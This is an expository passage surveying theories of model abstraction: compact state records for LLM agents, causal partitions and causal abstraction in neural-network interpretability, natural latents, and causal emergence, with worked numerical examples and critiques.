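Agents built on language models usually reread their whole history of observations and actions before each action. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) looked for a short record that could replace this history without retraining the model. A small program updates the record after each step, using only the old record, the last action and the new observation. A search guided by a language model proposes programs and keeps those that let the agent still succeed with less text.

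They considered three standards for such a record. The strictest requires the agent to choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full history. A weaker one requires only a similar success rate. They chose the weakest, which rules out only a large fall in the success rate, because it permits the shortest records and many tasks have more than one solution.

The programs cut the average input by up to 71 per cent on household tasks in a text-based simulator, and by up to 57 per cent on simulated science experiments. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 5.3 points higher, so the experiments showed no clear loss. But they tested each record on the same kind of task the search had selected it for.

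### When the purpose changes

The main objection to this approach is that purposes change. The robot's two-class model was perfect until its owner started to care about red rooms.

The usual reply is to preserve what a family of tasks needs. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of tasks, find which state features matter in each, and keep every feature that mattered in at least one. If the sample is large enough, the guarantees of the ladder carry over to new tasks from the same family. If the sample is small or the new task is unusual, the method may drop a feature that matters. For example, it would have dropped colour if none of the sampled tasks had involved red rooms.

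A wide family of possible rewards leaves little to discard. If any of the 10 colours might later earn a reward, the robot needs all 20 states again. A compromise is to list the outcomes on which rewards could depend. If those outcomes are going through a door and being in a red room, the four classes that predict both are enough for any reward based on them. The ε-transducer is the extreme case, where the list includes every observable outcome. It doesn't need a reward, but it keeps all 20 states for a robot that can see the walls.

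The practical benefits across tasks are also uncertain. *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning*, which studies agents that face one task after another, found that without suitable abstract actions, state abstractions helped only in the simplest settings.

A model is easier to adapt to a new purpose if the original observations are still available. When its owner adds colour to the model, the robot can look at the walls again, but a language-model agent that has kept only a short record may be unable to recover what its program discarded.

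## Fifth view: keep what changes the effect of an intervention

Suppose the air pressure in a town is low on a quarter of days, and a barometer's needle falls on exactly those days. A storm follows 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of the others. Someone who knows only the needle's position can forecast storms as well as someone who knows the pressure, so the needle's position is a sufficient summary for this purpose. It provides 0.32 bits of information about whether a storm is coming.

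Now suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand. This doesn't change the pressure, so the chance of a storm is the average over all days, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. Pushing the needle up gives the same chance. A summary that is perfect for prediction can therefore be useless for control. In causal inference, a model may merge two situations if bringing about either one would have the same effect.

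### Seeing a value and setting it

A *structural causal model* describes a system as a set of variables. A function computes each variable from some of the others and from unobserved factors, which follow a probability distribution. The intervention do(x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. For example, pushing a barometer's needle stops the pressure from determining the needle's position but doesn't change how pressure is related to storms.

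If H is an unobserved factor that affects both X and Y, the two kinds of probability are

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,h) P(h|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,h) P(h)

where the sums run over the values of H. They differ only in how they weight those values. Seeing x is evidence about h, and setting x is not.

Each formula gives a partition of the values of X. The *observational partition* puts two values in the same class if P(y|x) is the same for both, and the *causal partition* does so if P(y|do(x)) is the same for both. For storms, the observational partition keeps the two needle positions apart and the causal partition merges them. Whether the causal partition merges them depends on the target, though. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) point out in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that a barometer reading may well cause people to pack an umbrella.

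Their main example is a set of images that influence some behaviour, such as whether a neuron fires. One hidden coin flip determines whether an image contains a vertical bar, and a second determines whether it contains a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar and the first coin both directly affect the behaviour, but the vertical bar does not. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.5 if the first coin is heads, plus 0.3 if the image contains a horizontal bar.

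| Bars in the image | Probability when someone sees the image | Probability when someone sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal only | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Vertical only | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The observational partition has four classes and the causal partition has two. The best two-class summary for prediction is whether there is a vertical bar. This gives 0.19 bits of information about the behaviour, compared with 0.07 for the horizontal bar, but drawing or erasing a vertical bar does not change the behaviour.

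### The causal coarsening theorem

In the table, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. Under the *causal coarsening theorem* of Chalupka and colleagues, this is almost always true. Two images with different effects can share an observational class only if the influence of the hidden factors exactly cancels the difference. This would happen here if the first coin and the horizontal bar each added 0.4. The probability of the outcome would then be 0.5 whether we observed an image with only a vertical bar or one with only a horizontal bar, but it would be 0.3 if we set the first image and 0.7 if we set the second.

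"Almost always" means that such coincidences have probability zero if one draws the model's probabilities from a continuous distribution. Whether this is true depends on what one holds fixed. The 2014 statement claims too much because it fixes the observational partition, and among all models that give two images the same observational probability, most do so through cancellation. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) avoids this problem by instead fixing the causal partition and the grouping of images by their relation to the hidden factors. It also extends the theorem to continuous variables by dividing their values into bins.

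The theorem also assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and is not part of it, and that someone can change the image without changing the hidden factors.

It reduces the number of experiments needed. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, far too many to test. If ordinary observations show that the images fall into four observational classes, testing one image from each is enough. With real data, near-coincidences cause trouble as well as exact ones, because a small sample may not separate two classes with nearly equal probabilities. A single experiment for both could then give the wrong answer for one of them.

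Knowing the effects of the observed images also doesn't guarantee correct answers for new ones. Chalupka and colleagues trained a neural network on labels obtained in this way, then used it to alter images to switch the behaviour's cause on or off. About 40 per cent of the alterations failed at first, and about 6 per cent failed after 20 rounds of testing altered images and retraining the network on the results.

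The same method can find effects as well as causes. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) simulated 100 neurons responding to images. A horizontal bar usually made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse, and a vertical bar usually gave the same neurons a 30-hertz rhythm. The other neurons did not respond to the images but showed a conspicuous rhythm of their own half the time. Sorting the recordings by appearance would therefore have split every true class in two. An algorithm that grouped recordings by how likely each image was to produce them found the four real responses: pulse, rhythm, both or neither. For data from such experiments, this grouping of responses is a minimal sufficient statistic.

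### Intervening on a summary

If all members of a class have the same effect, it doesn't matter which of them an intervention produces. A model usually contains several summaries that affect one another, however, and then the whole coarse model has to match the detailed one. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general condition for this, called an *exact transformation*. Let L be the detailed model, H the coarse one, τ the map from detailed states to coarse states, and ω the map from detailed interventions to coarse ones. Then for every permitted intervention i,

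τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention into the coarse model and carrying it out there.

This condition doesn't specify which parts of L correspond to a given variable in H. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added a requirement for this correspondence. In a *constructive abstraction*, each coarse variable depends only on its own block of detailed variables. The blocks don't overlap, and some detailed variables may belong to none.

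Conditions of this kind are called *causal abstraction*, and there are many variants. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that many of them share the equation above, but note that researchers don't agree on which one suits which situation. For models that don't match exactly, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, measure the error as the largest distance between the results of the two routes. They calculate it separately for observations and interventions, so a coarse model can have no error on one and a large error on the other.

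### Total cholesterol

A coarse model can match a detailed one only if merged values have the same effects on the coarse variables that follow. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the *abstract invariance condition* in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. It must hold for every setting of the unobserved factors, so it is stricter than the causal partition. For example, if two drugs each cure half of all patients, but different halves, they belong to the same causal class, yet merging them violates the condition.

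Cholesterol is a common example of a violation. Blood carries it in two main forms, HDL and LDL. LDL raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL is usually said to lower it, though HDL may be more like the barometer, since several drugs that raise it have failed to prevent heart attacks. In Xia and Bareinboim's simplified model, each form is either high (1) or low (0), and total cholesterol is their sum. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise.

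A total cholesterol of 1 can mean either high LDL or high HDL. In this example the two are equally common, so people with a total of 1 have heart disease with probability 0.5. That forecast is correct when nothing else is known about the person. But if a treatment produces the total of 1, the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on whether the treatment raises LDL or HDL. A coarse model that keeps only the total can't predict both probabilities, because it represents the two treatments as the same intervention.

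### The effect of a cheap plan

Discarding such summaries isn't always practical, because many data sets contain nothing better. Xia and Bareinboim therefore ask what a coarse intervention could mean when the condition fails.

In their example, two companies sell three insurance plans. Plans A and B are cheap, and plan C is expensive. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under A or C, but only 0.1 under B. Half of each company's customers have plan C. At the first company, 40 per cent have A and 10 per cent have B. At the second, 10 per cent have A and 40 per cent have B.

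An analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. Xia and Bareinboim interpret "give this customer a cheap plan" as a random choice between A and B, in the proportions in which the customer's company sells them. The probability that a claim succeeds is then

First company: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Second company: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

In the detailed model, the company makes no difference to a claim once the plan is known. Merging the cheap plans adds a causal link from company to claim in the coarse model, because the company is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has.

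Xia and Bareinboim call such a model a *projected abstraction*. It splits a variable into a part that the coarse model keeps, such as "cheap", and a part that it treats as unobserved chance, such as "A or B". They give rules for adding the links this requires, and prove that no smaller set of links is enough in general. They also prove that one can use the resulting model to answer every question about the coarse variables correctly, including questions about what would have happened otherwise, under their interpretation of coarse interventions.

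The extra links improved estimates in a test by Xia and Bareinboim, who reduced coloured images of digits to "light" or "dark" and estimated how the shade affected a colour label. A model without the extra link did not learn the right answer even with more data. With the link, the model's error kept falling as the data grew, and was lower than that of a model that used the full images.

The interpretation remains ambiguous. Without the company's sales figures, the effect of a cheap plan could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Even with them, the average effect depends on how customers are split between the companies. It is 0.50 if they divide equally and 0.60 if 70 per cent use the first company, although the plans are the same in both cases.

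Xia and Bareinboim considered other interpretations. One is to give each customer the cheap plan they would have bought anyway, but this doesn't cover customers who would have bought plan C. It also depends on what each customer would have done without the intervention, which usually can't be observed after intervening. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), the computer scientist Judea Pearl concluded in 2017 that any exact probability for an "either A or B" intervention requires ad hoc assumptions.

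Sales proportions are a sensible choice if the company keeps assigning cheap plans as before. They give the wrong answer for a customer who can ask for plan A by name, or for a regulator who bans plan B, because both need the distinction the analyst dropped.

### Which actions count as interventions?

Even when nothing has been merged, someone has to decide which actions count as which intervention. A model defines do(x) mathematically, but people act by pushing needles, prescribing drugs or changing laws.

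*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and should try again. When he finds an action that changes only B, she says her prediction is confirmed. By this standard she could never be wrong, even if B caused A.

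They prove that several reasonable-sounding requirements for matching actions to interventions together imply this kind of circularity, so any model that fits the observations passes every experiment. One can avoid this by giving up one of the requirements and deciding which actions count as an intervention without using the model's prediction. For the barometer, one might count only touching the needle. Pumping air out of the room would also lower the needle, and someone who counted both actions would have to check that they had the same effects.

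### A causal information bottleneck

The information bottleneck would keep the vertical bar in the example above, because it is the better predictor. Francisco Simoes, Mehdi Dastani and Thijs van Ommen proposed a causal version in 2024. It replaces the information that a summary Z provides about Y with the amount by which setting Z reduces uncertainty about Y. One then minimises

I(X;Z) − β [H(Y) − average of H(Y|do(z))]

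In the image example, the uncertainty about the behaviour, H(Y), is 1 bit. Setting the horizontal bar makes the probability of the behaviour 0.35 or 0.65, depending on the setting, and lowers the uncertainty to 0.93 bits, a gain of 0.07 bits. Setting the vertical bar does not reduce the uncertainty, so no value of β makes it worth storing. In the barometer example, the best causal summary of the needle stores nothing.

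This method can trade a small loss of control for a smaller model, which the causal partition can't do. But someone must still choose the target Y and how often each setting of Z occurs in the average. If members of a class have different effects, do(z) is ambiguous in the same way as "a cheap plan". Similar measures of causal information underlie *causal emergence*, the claim that a coarse model can have stronger causal effects than the detailed one.

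### Does a network implement an algorithm?

Neural networks are a good test case for causal abstraction because a researcher can set any number inside a network and rerun it. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, many researchers think a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. An algorithm receives four binary inputs, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and answers "yes" if both checks give the same result. Their network has four units in its first hidden layer, which compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with negative results replaced by zero. The first two units have the same value exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they represent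 the result of the first check.

An *interchange intervention* tests this. For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the two checks give different results, so the answer is "no". The researcher runs the network on this input but replaces the first two hidden values with those from a run on 1, 0, 1, 0, where the first pair is unequal. If the network implements the algorithm, both checks now fail, and the answer should change to "yes" because their results match. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

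Real networks seldom match so neatly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, swaps could change each number separately. By layer 11, only the total of all three remained. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, but none fitted every input. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different algorithms describe different inputs, which makes the account more accurate but means that each algorithm covers fewer inputs.

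One hypothesis, that the network represents only the total, scored perfectly at every layer, but it is the least informative because it has no intermediate steps that could be wrong. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence.

### The objection from flexible maps

In most networks, no single group of neurons corresponds to a variable in the algorithm. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map to a layer's values and look for the variable in the result. The map is usually linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

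*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map is allowed, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs leave different values in each layer, and that some setting of those values can produce each output. Roughly, each layer then still identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can itself perform the computation credited to the network. It can work out the algorithm's variables from the layer's values and, after a swap, select hidden values that lead to the required output.

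Their experiments show that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on this task for language models with random, untrained weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. On a task like the equality checks above, interchange accuracy for random networks was over 80 per cent.

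One reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always. A linear search could then miss an algorithm that the network uses.

Another possible reply is to require each concept to have its own block of variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adopts this requirement because agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents a concept. The requirement rules out some arbitrary matches, but it isn't enough to meet the objection, because a flexible map can create the blocks. Sutter and colleagues' matches already have separate blocks after the transformation.

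Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. On this view, an algorithm explains a network if it helps predict what the network will do in new situations. This is a better test than accuracy on the swaps used to fit the map. An algorithm matched to a random network should fail the test, because it wrongly predicts that the unaltered network can do the task. The test is less decisive when two algorithms both predict the trained network's ordinary answers and differ only about the steps in between.

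Sutter and colleagues found that, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. If a trained network needs a much simpler map to match an algorithm than an untrained one does, that is some evidence that the network learned the algorithm during training. How simple the map has to be is still a matter of judgement, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh its complexity against its accuracy.

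## Sixth view: keep what any other model would also contain

Two people can make the same predictions with models that contain different concepts. Since about 2020, the researcher John Wentworth has asked which concepts both models would still have to contain. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticises his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, summarises it as the claim that much of the world has short summaries that keep what matters for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same summaries.

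Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out exact conditions under which one model's concept must be present in another. They hope to learn when people can translate an AI system's concepts into their own, and which scientific concepts will survive a change of theory.

### Information that reaches far away

In his early work, Wentworth defined an abstraction of a system as the information about it that remains relevant far away. The speed of a turning gear can matter to someone a few metres away, but nobody could predict any effect there from the thermal motion of one of its atoms. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method for magnets similarly keeps the information that a block of spins carries about its distant environment.

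Wentworth's *telephone theorem* of 2021 takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let M₁ be the original message and Mₙ what the nth player hears, which depends only on what the player before heard. By the data processing inequality, the information about M₁ can never grow along the line. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. Far enough along, neighbouring players would therefore make nearly the same guess about the original:

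P(M₁|Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁|Mₙ₊₁)

The difference shrinks towards zero as n grows, so in the long run the players either lose a piece of information or pass it on almost perfectly. Suppose the message is two random bits, and each player repeats the first correctly but gets the second wrong 10 per cent of the time. After one step, the second bit provides 0.53 bits of information about its original value. After ten steps it provides 0.008 bits, while the first bit still provides one bit.

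Wentworth sometimes cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through small summaries. In a 2023 critique of his programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the theorem also holds for players who repeat an entire encyclopedia without error. They also objected that the theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance. The gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy, so it would be lost in the limit. Wentworth accepted both points. His later work with Lorell doesn't require a chain or an infinite limit.

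### Mediation and redundancy

The newer theory divides part of the world into two pieces, X₁ and X₂. A *latent* is a variable that a model adds to explain them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines two properties that a latent Λ can have.

Λ *mediates* between the pieces if they are independent given its value:

P(x₁,x₂|λ) = P(x₁|λ) P(x₂|λ)

Λ is *redundant* if each piece alone is enough to work out its value:

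H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0

A *natural latent* has both properties. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses a field of sunflowers and tulips as an example. The sunflowers are yellow and mostly over 1.5 metres tall, and the tulips are red and under a metre. Height and colour are correlated across the whole field, but not within either species, so species mediates between them. Either measurement alone is also enough to identify the species. In the guide's phrase, a natural latent captures "all and only" the information that the two measurements share.

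Each property is easy to achieve without the other. A complete record of every plant's height keeps too much, but it mediates, because once we know the height exactly, the colour can't tell us any more about it. A constant is redundant because anyone can work out its value without looking, though it keeps too little.

### Why a mediator determines everything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if Λ mediates between two pieces and R is redundant over them, then Λ determines R. They picture Λ as the only channel between the pieces. Any information present in both must have passed through Λ, so Λ must contain it.

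The exact case has a short proof. Since R is redundant, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal R, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. By the theorem, every other mediator therefore determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same pieces determine each other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

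The theorem also holds approximately:

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

The first term on the right is the *mediation error*, the information that the pieces still share once we know Λ. The other two are *redundancy errors*, each the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one piece.

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 flips. She considers every bias equally likely beforehand. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches.

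Suppose R is the median of the first batch, which is simply whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines R exactly. The second usually gives the same answer, and leaves serious doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6 per cent. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R. If each batch is allowed that much error, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines R to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch's error is actually zero, so the bound above gives 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

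The median is almost redundant, but it is a poor mediator. The table compares it with other summaries of the first batch. The redundancy error is calculated for someone who sees only the second batch.

| Summary of the first batch | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 0 |
| Whether heads or tails came up more often | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| The share of heads, sorted into ten equal ranges | 1.0 | 0.44 |
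| The exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) discusses a similar example with a die and takes the natural latent to be the bias "to reasonable precision". For the coin, using narrower ranges lowers one error and raises the other, and no width brings both close to zero. Ten ranges still capture most of the 3.9 bits that the batches share.

### When natural latents exist

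An exact natural latent exists only if some function of the first piece equals some function of the second with certainty, and the pieces are independent given that shared value. In a table of the probabilities of every pair (x₁,x₂), the rows and columns can then be rearranged into separate blocks, with zeros everywhere else and independence inside each block. The natural latent is the label of the block that contains the pair.

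Exact natural latents are rare because, unless the pieces are independent, some pairs must have zero probability. An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, points out that if every pair has some positive probability, an exact natural latent exists only when the pieces are independent, and it is then a constant. Suppose that 1 per cent of the plants in the field break the pattern, half of them tall and red and half short and yellow. If we record only "tall" or "short" and "red" or "yellow", no exact natural latent exists. Colour is still a good approximation to one, because it mediates perfectly and knowing a plant's height leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its colour.

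If X₁ is the past of a process and X₂ is its future, the predictive state mediates between them, and the past determines that state. The state is a natural latent only if the future determines it too. The future does so in the even process, but in the golden mean process it can leave the state uncertain. A predictor of the golden mean process still needs that state, so the sixth view can leave out a distinction that the first requires.

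Wentworth and Lorell expect good approximate natural latents in systems with a lot of repetition. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium each give a precise estimate of the temperature, and chaotic motion makes their other details almost independent. They also expect one in a Markov chain that conserves one component of its state over a long period while scrambling the rest. The conserved component is a natural latent between the start and the end, much like the slow quantities that physicists keep. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias are too few to make the bias a good natural latent, because they share only 0.08 bits of information and neither comes close to determining the bias.

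### Latents that neither piece can pin down

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that someone who has seen one piece learns nothing more about Λ from the other:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0 and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0

A latent that mediates and meets this condition is a *stochastic* natural latent. It is *deterministic* if each piece also determines its value exactly. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up and the person in front of it gets goosebumps whenever the temperature is below a certain threshold. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, because someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the goosebumps, but still doesn't know it exactly. The deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is below the threshold.

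The coin's bias fits the stochastic definition better than the deterministic one, but still with an error. Seeing the second batch as well as the first doubles the data, which narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2 and so adds half a bit of information about it. This error is half a bit however long the batches are, but it becomes a smaller fraction of the information they share, which is 8.9 bits with a million flips in each batch.

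Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data because the definition treats all three variables alike, so one can search for three variables where each mediates between the other two. Deterministic natural latents give cleaner guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too.

In August 2025 they published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve it, but report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that one of its steps fails, with no limit on the error it can introduce. They still thought the conjecture was true. In long computer searches over small examples, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82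 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with the help of language models and checked by computer in Lean. It shows that for any stochastic latent there is a deterministic one with at most 1,771 times its total error, and contributors soon reduced that factor to 96. This settles the conjecture, but the guarantee is still weak in practice, because a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits only guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about one bit.

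### Translating between two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of X₁ and X₂, and each model has its own latent. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ together. They may disagree about everything else.
- They divide this part of the world into the same two pieces.
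- Each agent's latent mediates between the pieces, so it accounts for everything that connects them.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. If her latent is natural, the guarantee follows from the main theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and hers is redundant. Conversely, if Alice has her guarantee, it must hold whichever mediator Bob chooses. He can use a complete copy of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ mediates between itself and X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also copy X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and it is therefore redundant.

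In the field of flowers, Bob may sort the plants into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different limits on height and colour from the ones Alice uses for tulips and sunflowers. If both models predict the plants well, "snark" will mean almost the same as "tulip". A scientist could apply the theorem to an older and a newer theory. If the older theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and the newer theory accounts for everything that connects those parts, then any natural latent in the older theory must be a function of the newer theory's latents.

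The guarantee applies in only one direction. If Bob's latent records every plant's exact height, he can work out the species in Alice's latent, but she can't work out the heights from the species. The guarantee also holds for every possible Bob, including one who copies the data. The theorem doesn't rule out that people who learn in similar ways share many concepts that aren't natural latents.

The assumption about predictions excludes some of the cases that matter most. If an AI system predicts X₁ and X₂ better than people do, its probabilities differ from theirs, and the theorem doesn't apply to those pieces. People would have to find other pieces about which they and the system make the same predictions.

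Wentworth and Lorell also offer an intuition, rather than a theorem, for why different minds might converge on natural latents. A system with little memory benefits from using the smallest mediator, and one with unreliable inputs benefits from tracking what many inputs reveal. Another critic has argued that a claim about what minds learn needs a theory of learning that covers how much data and computation it takes to find a given concept.

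### Who decides what the pieces are?

One of Chan, Lang and Jenner's main objections is to the second assumption, about dividing the world in the same way. They imagine two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to its right. If the world is divided into the two particles' positions, either position shows which side both particles are on. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by its centre of mass and the distance between them, and those two numbers may carry no information about each other.

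The same thing happens with two random bits that agree 90 per cent of the time. The two bits share 0.53 bits of information. If we instead record the first bit and whether the second agrees with it, we keep the same facts, but the two recorded values share no information.

Wentworth replied that space and causation give strong reasons to divide the world into local regions, and that a variable mixing the states of five distant places would be a strange choice. Chan and colleagues weren't convinced, because a centre of mass mixes distant places and is still a reasonable variable. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes that the agents already agree on a division.

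### A dog is not visible in one atom

Another objection is that most everyday concepts fail the redundancy condition. A single atom of a dog doesn't show that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom could be part of a cat. Similarly, one of three objects on a floor doesn't show that there are three.

With more than two pieces, a weaker condition is that one can work out the latent even when any one piece is missing. Suppose three people each know two secrets, and each pair of people has one secret in common. Any two people together know all three secrets, but no one person does, so the set of secrets is redundant in the weak sense but not in the strong sense. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* shows that with many pieces, a guarantee of translation requires only the weaker form, because a copy of all the pieces but one always mediates, and Bob could use that copy as his latent.

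For the dog, the weak condition is too lenient, because we could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the animal. An intermediate condition might require that most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms be enough to recognise it. But information can be spread across many variables so that it can be recovered from any sample of that size, while smaller samples contain none of it. Such codes seem to need variables that each hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the variables might make this condition work, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

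Choosing larger pieces avoids the problem in some cases. A piece of tissue that contains DNA identifies the species, and so does almost any frame of a film of the dog. Larger pieces also reduce the general error bounds, which grow with the number of pieces, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. But someone who chooses the pieces so that "dog" comes out as a natural latent is already using the concept the theory was meant to find.

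Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows a separate latent for each group of pieces instead of a single latent, so the three people above would have three latents, one for each shared secret. The theory also includes a theorem about when two models must agree, and the agreement between natural latents is a special case of that theorem.

### Shared information that is hard to read or not worth having

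Even when the theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, computing that function may be impractical. If Bob's model stores each plant's species in encrypted form, it contains the species in the information-theoretic sense, but Alice can't read it without the key. Chan and colleagues made this objection using functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Wentworth agreed that the theory lacked an account of how minds encode their abstractions. For much the same reason, someone using a very flexible map can find an algorithm in a random neural network.

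Information that several parts share also isn't necessarily important. If a hospital prints a patient's record number on every page of a file, any natural latent over the pages must include the number because it is redundant across them, whether or not it matters to the patient's treatment. Conversely, an engineer inspecting a bridge needs to know about a crack in one bolt, but the natural latent over the bridge's parts would leave it out if no other part showed any sign of it. The theory picks out concepts that are easy to share, but engineers and doctors often need others.

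### Few direct tests

Wentworth regards the natural abstraction hypothesis as a claim about the world that experiments must ultimately test. In 2023, almost two years after he announced a project to test it, Chan and colleagues complained that there had been no major test. Wentworth had tried a few small experiments without writing them up. An attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, mostly failed. He reported more success with a version of the idea in a network that generates images.

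Chan and colleagues sketched a test that uses handwritten digits. A program would look for the smallest summary of an image that makes its pixels independent of one another. If the theory is right, this summary should record the digit, the handwriting style, and little else. They warned that the calculations might be too hard, and that a summary could contain the right information in a form nobody could interpret.

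The main advances since then, including the translation theorem and the 2026 proof, have been mathematical. Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. Even if they do, no one has yet shown that what the networks share is a natural latent.

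## Can a coarse model be better than the fine model it summarises?

All six views concern distinctions that a model can drop with little or no loss. Some researchers make the stronger claim that dropping distinctions can improve a model. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, which implies that a summary never holds more information about anything than the data behind it. The inequality compares the two under the same probabilities, and only a user who knows those probabilities and can do any calculation can extract all the information in the data. Each argument that a summary can be better drops one of these conditions.

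### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel's theory of *causal emergence* concerns how strongly a system's present state controls its next one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this by *effective information*. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often, and the effective information is the mutual information between the state X that was set and the state Y that follows:

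EI = I(X;Y), where each value of X has probability 1/n

One of Hoel's examples has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random. The eighth state never changes. If the experimenter sets all eight equally often, all eight are equally likely to come next, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the experimenter set one of the seven leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, and knowing that it was the eighth leaves none. So

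EI = 3 − (7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits

(Hoel gives 0.55.) Merging the seven states into one gives a two-state chain that always stays in its starting state. Setting each state half the time gives 1 bit of effective information. If 999 of 1,000 states moved at random among themselves, the detailed chain would have 0.01 bits and the merged one would still have 1 bit.

The effect doesn't depend on randomness. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six logic gates in which many states lead to the same next state. Its effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits after merging.

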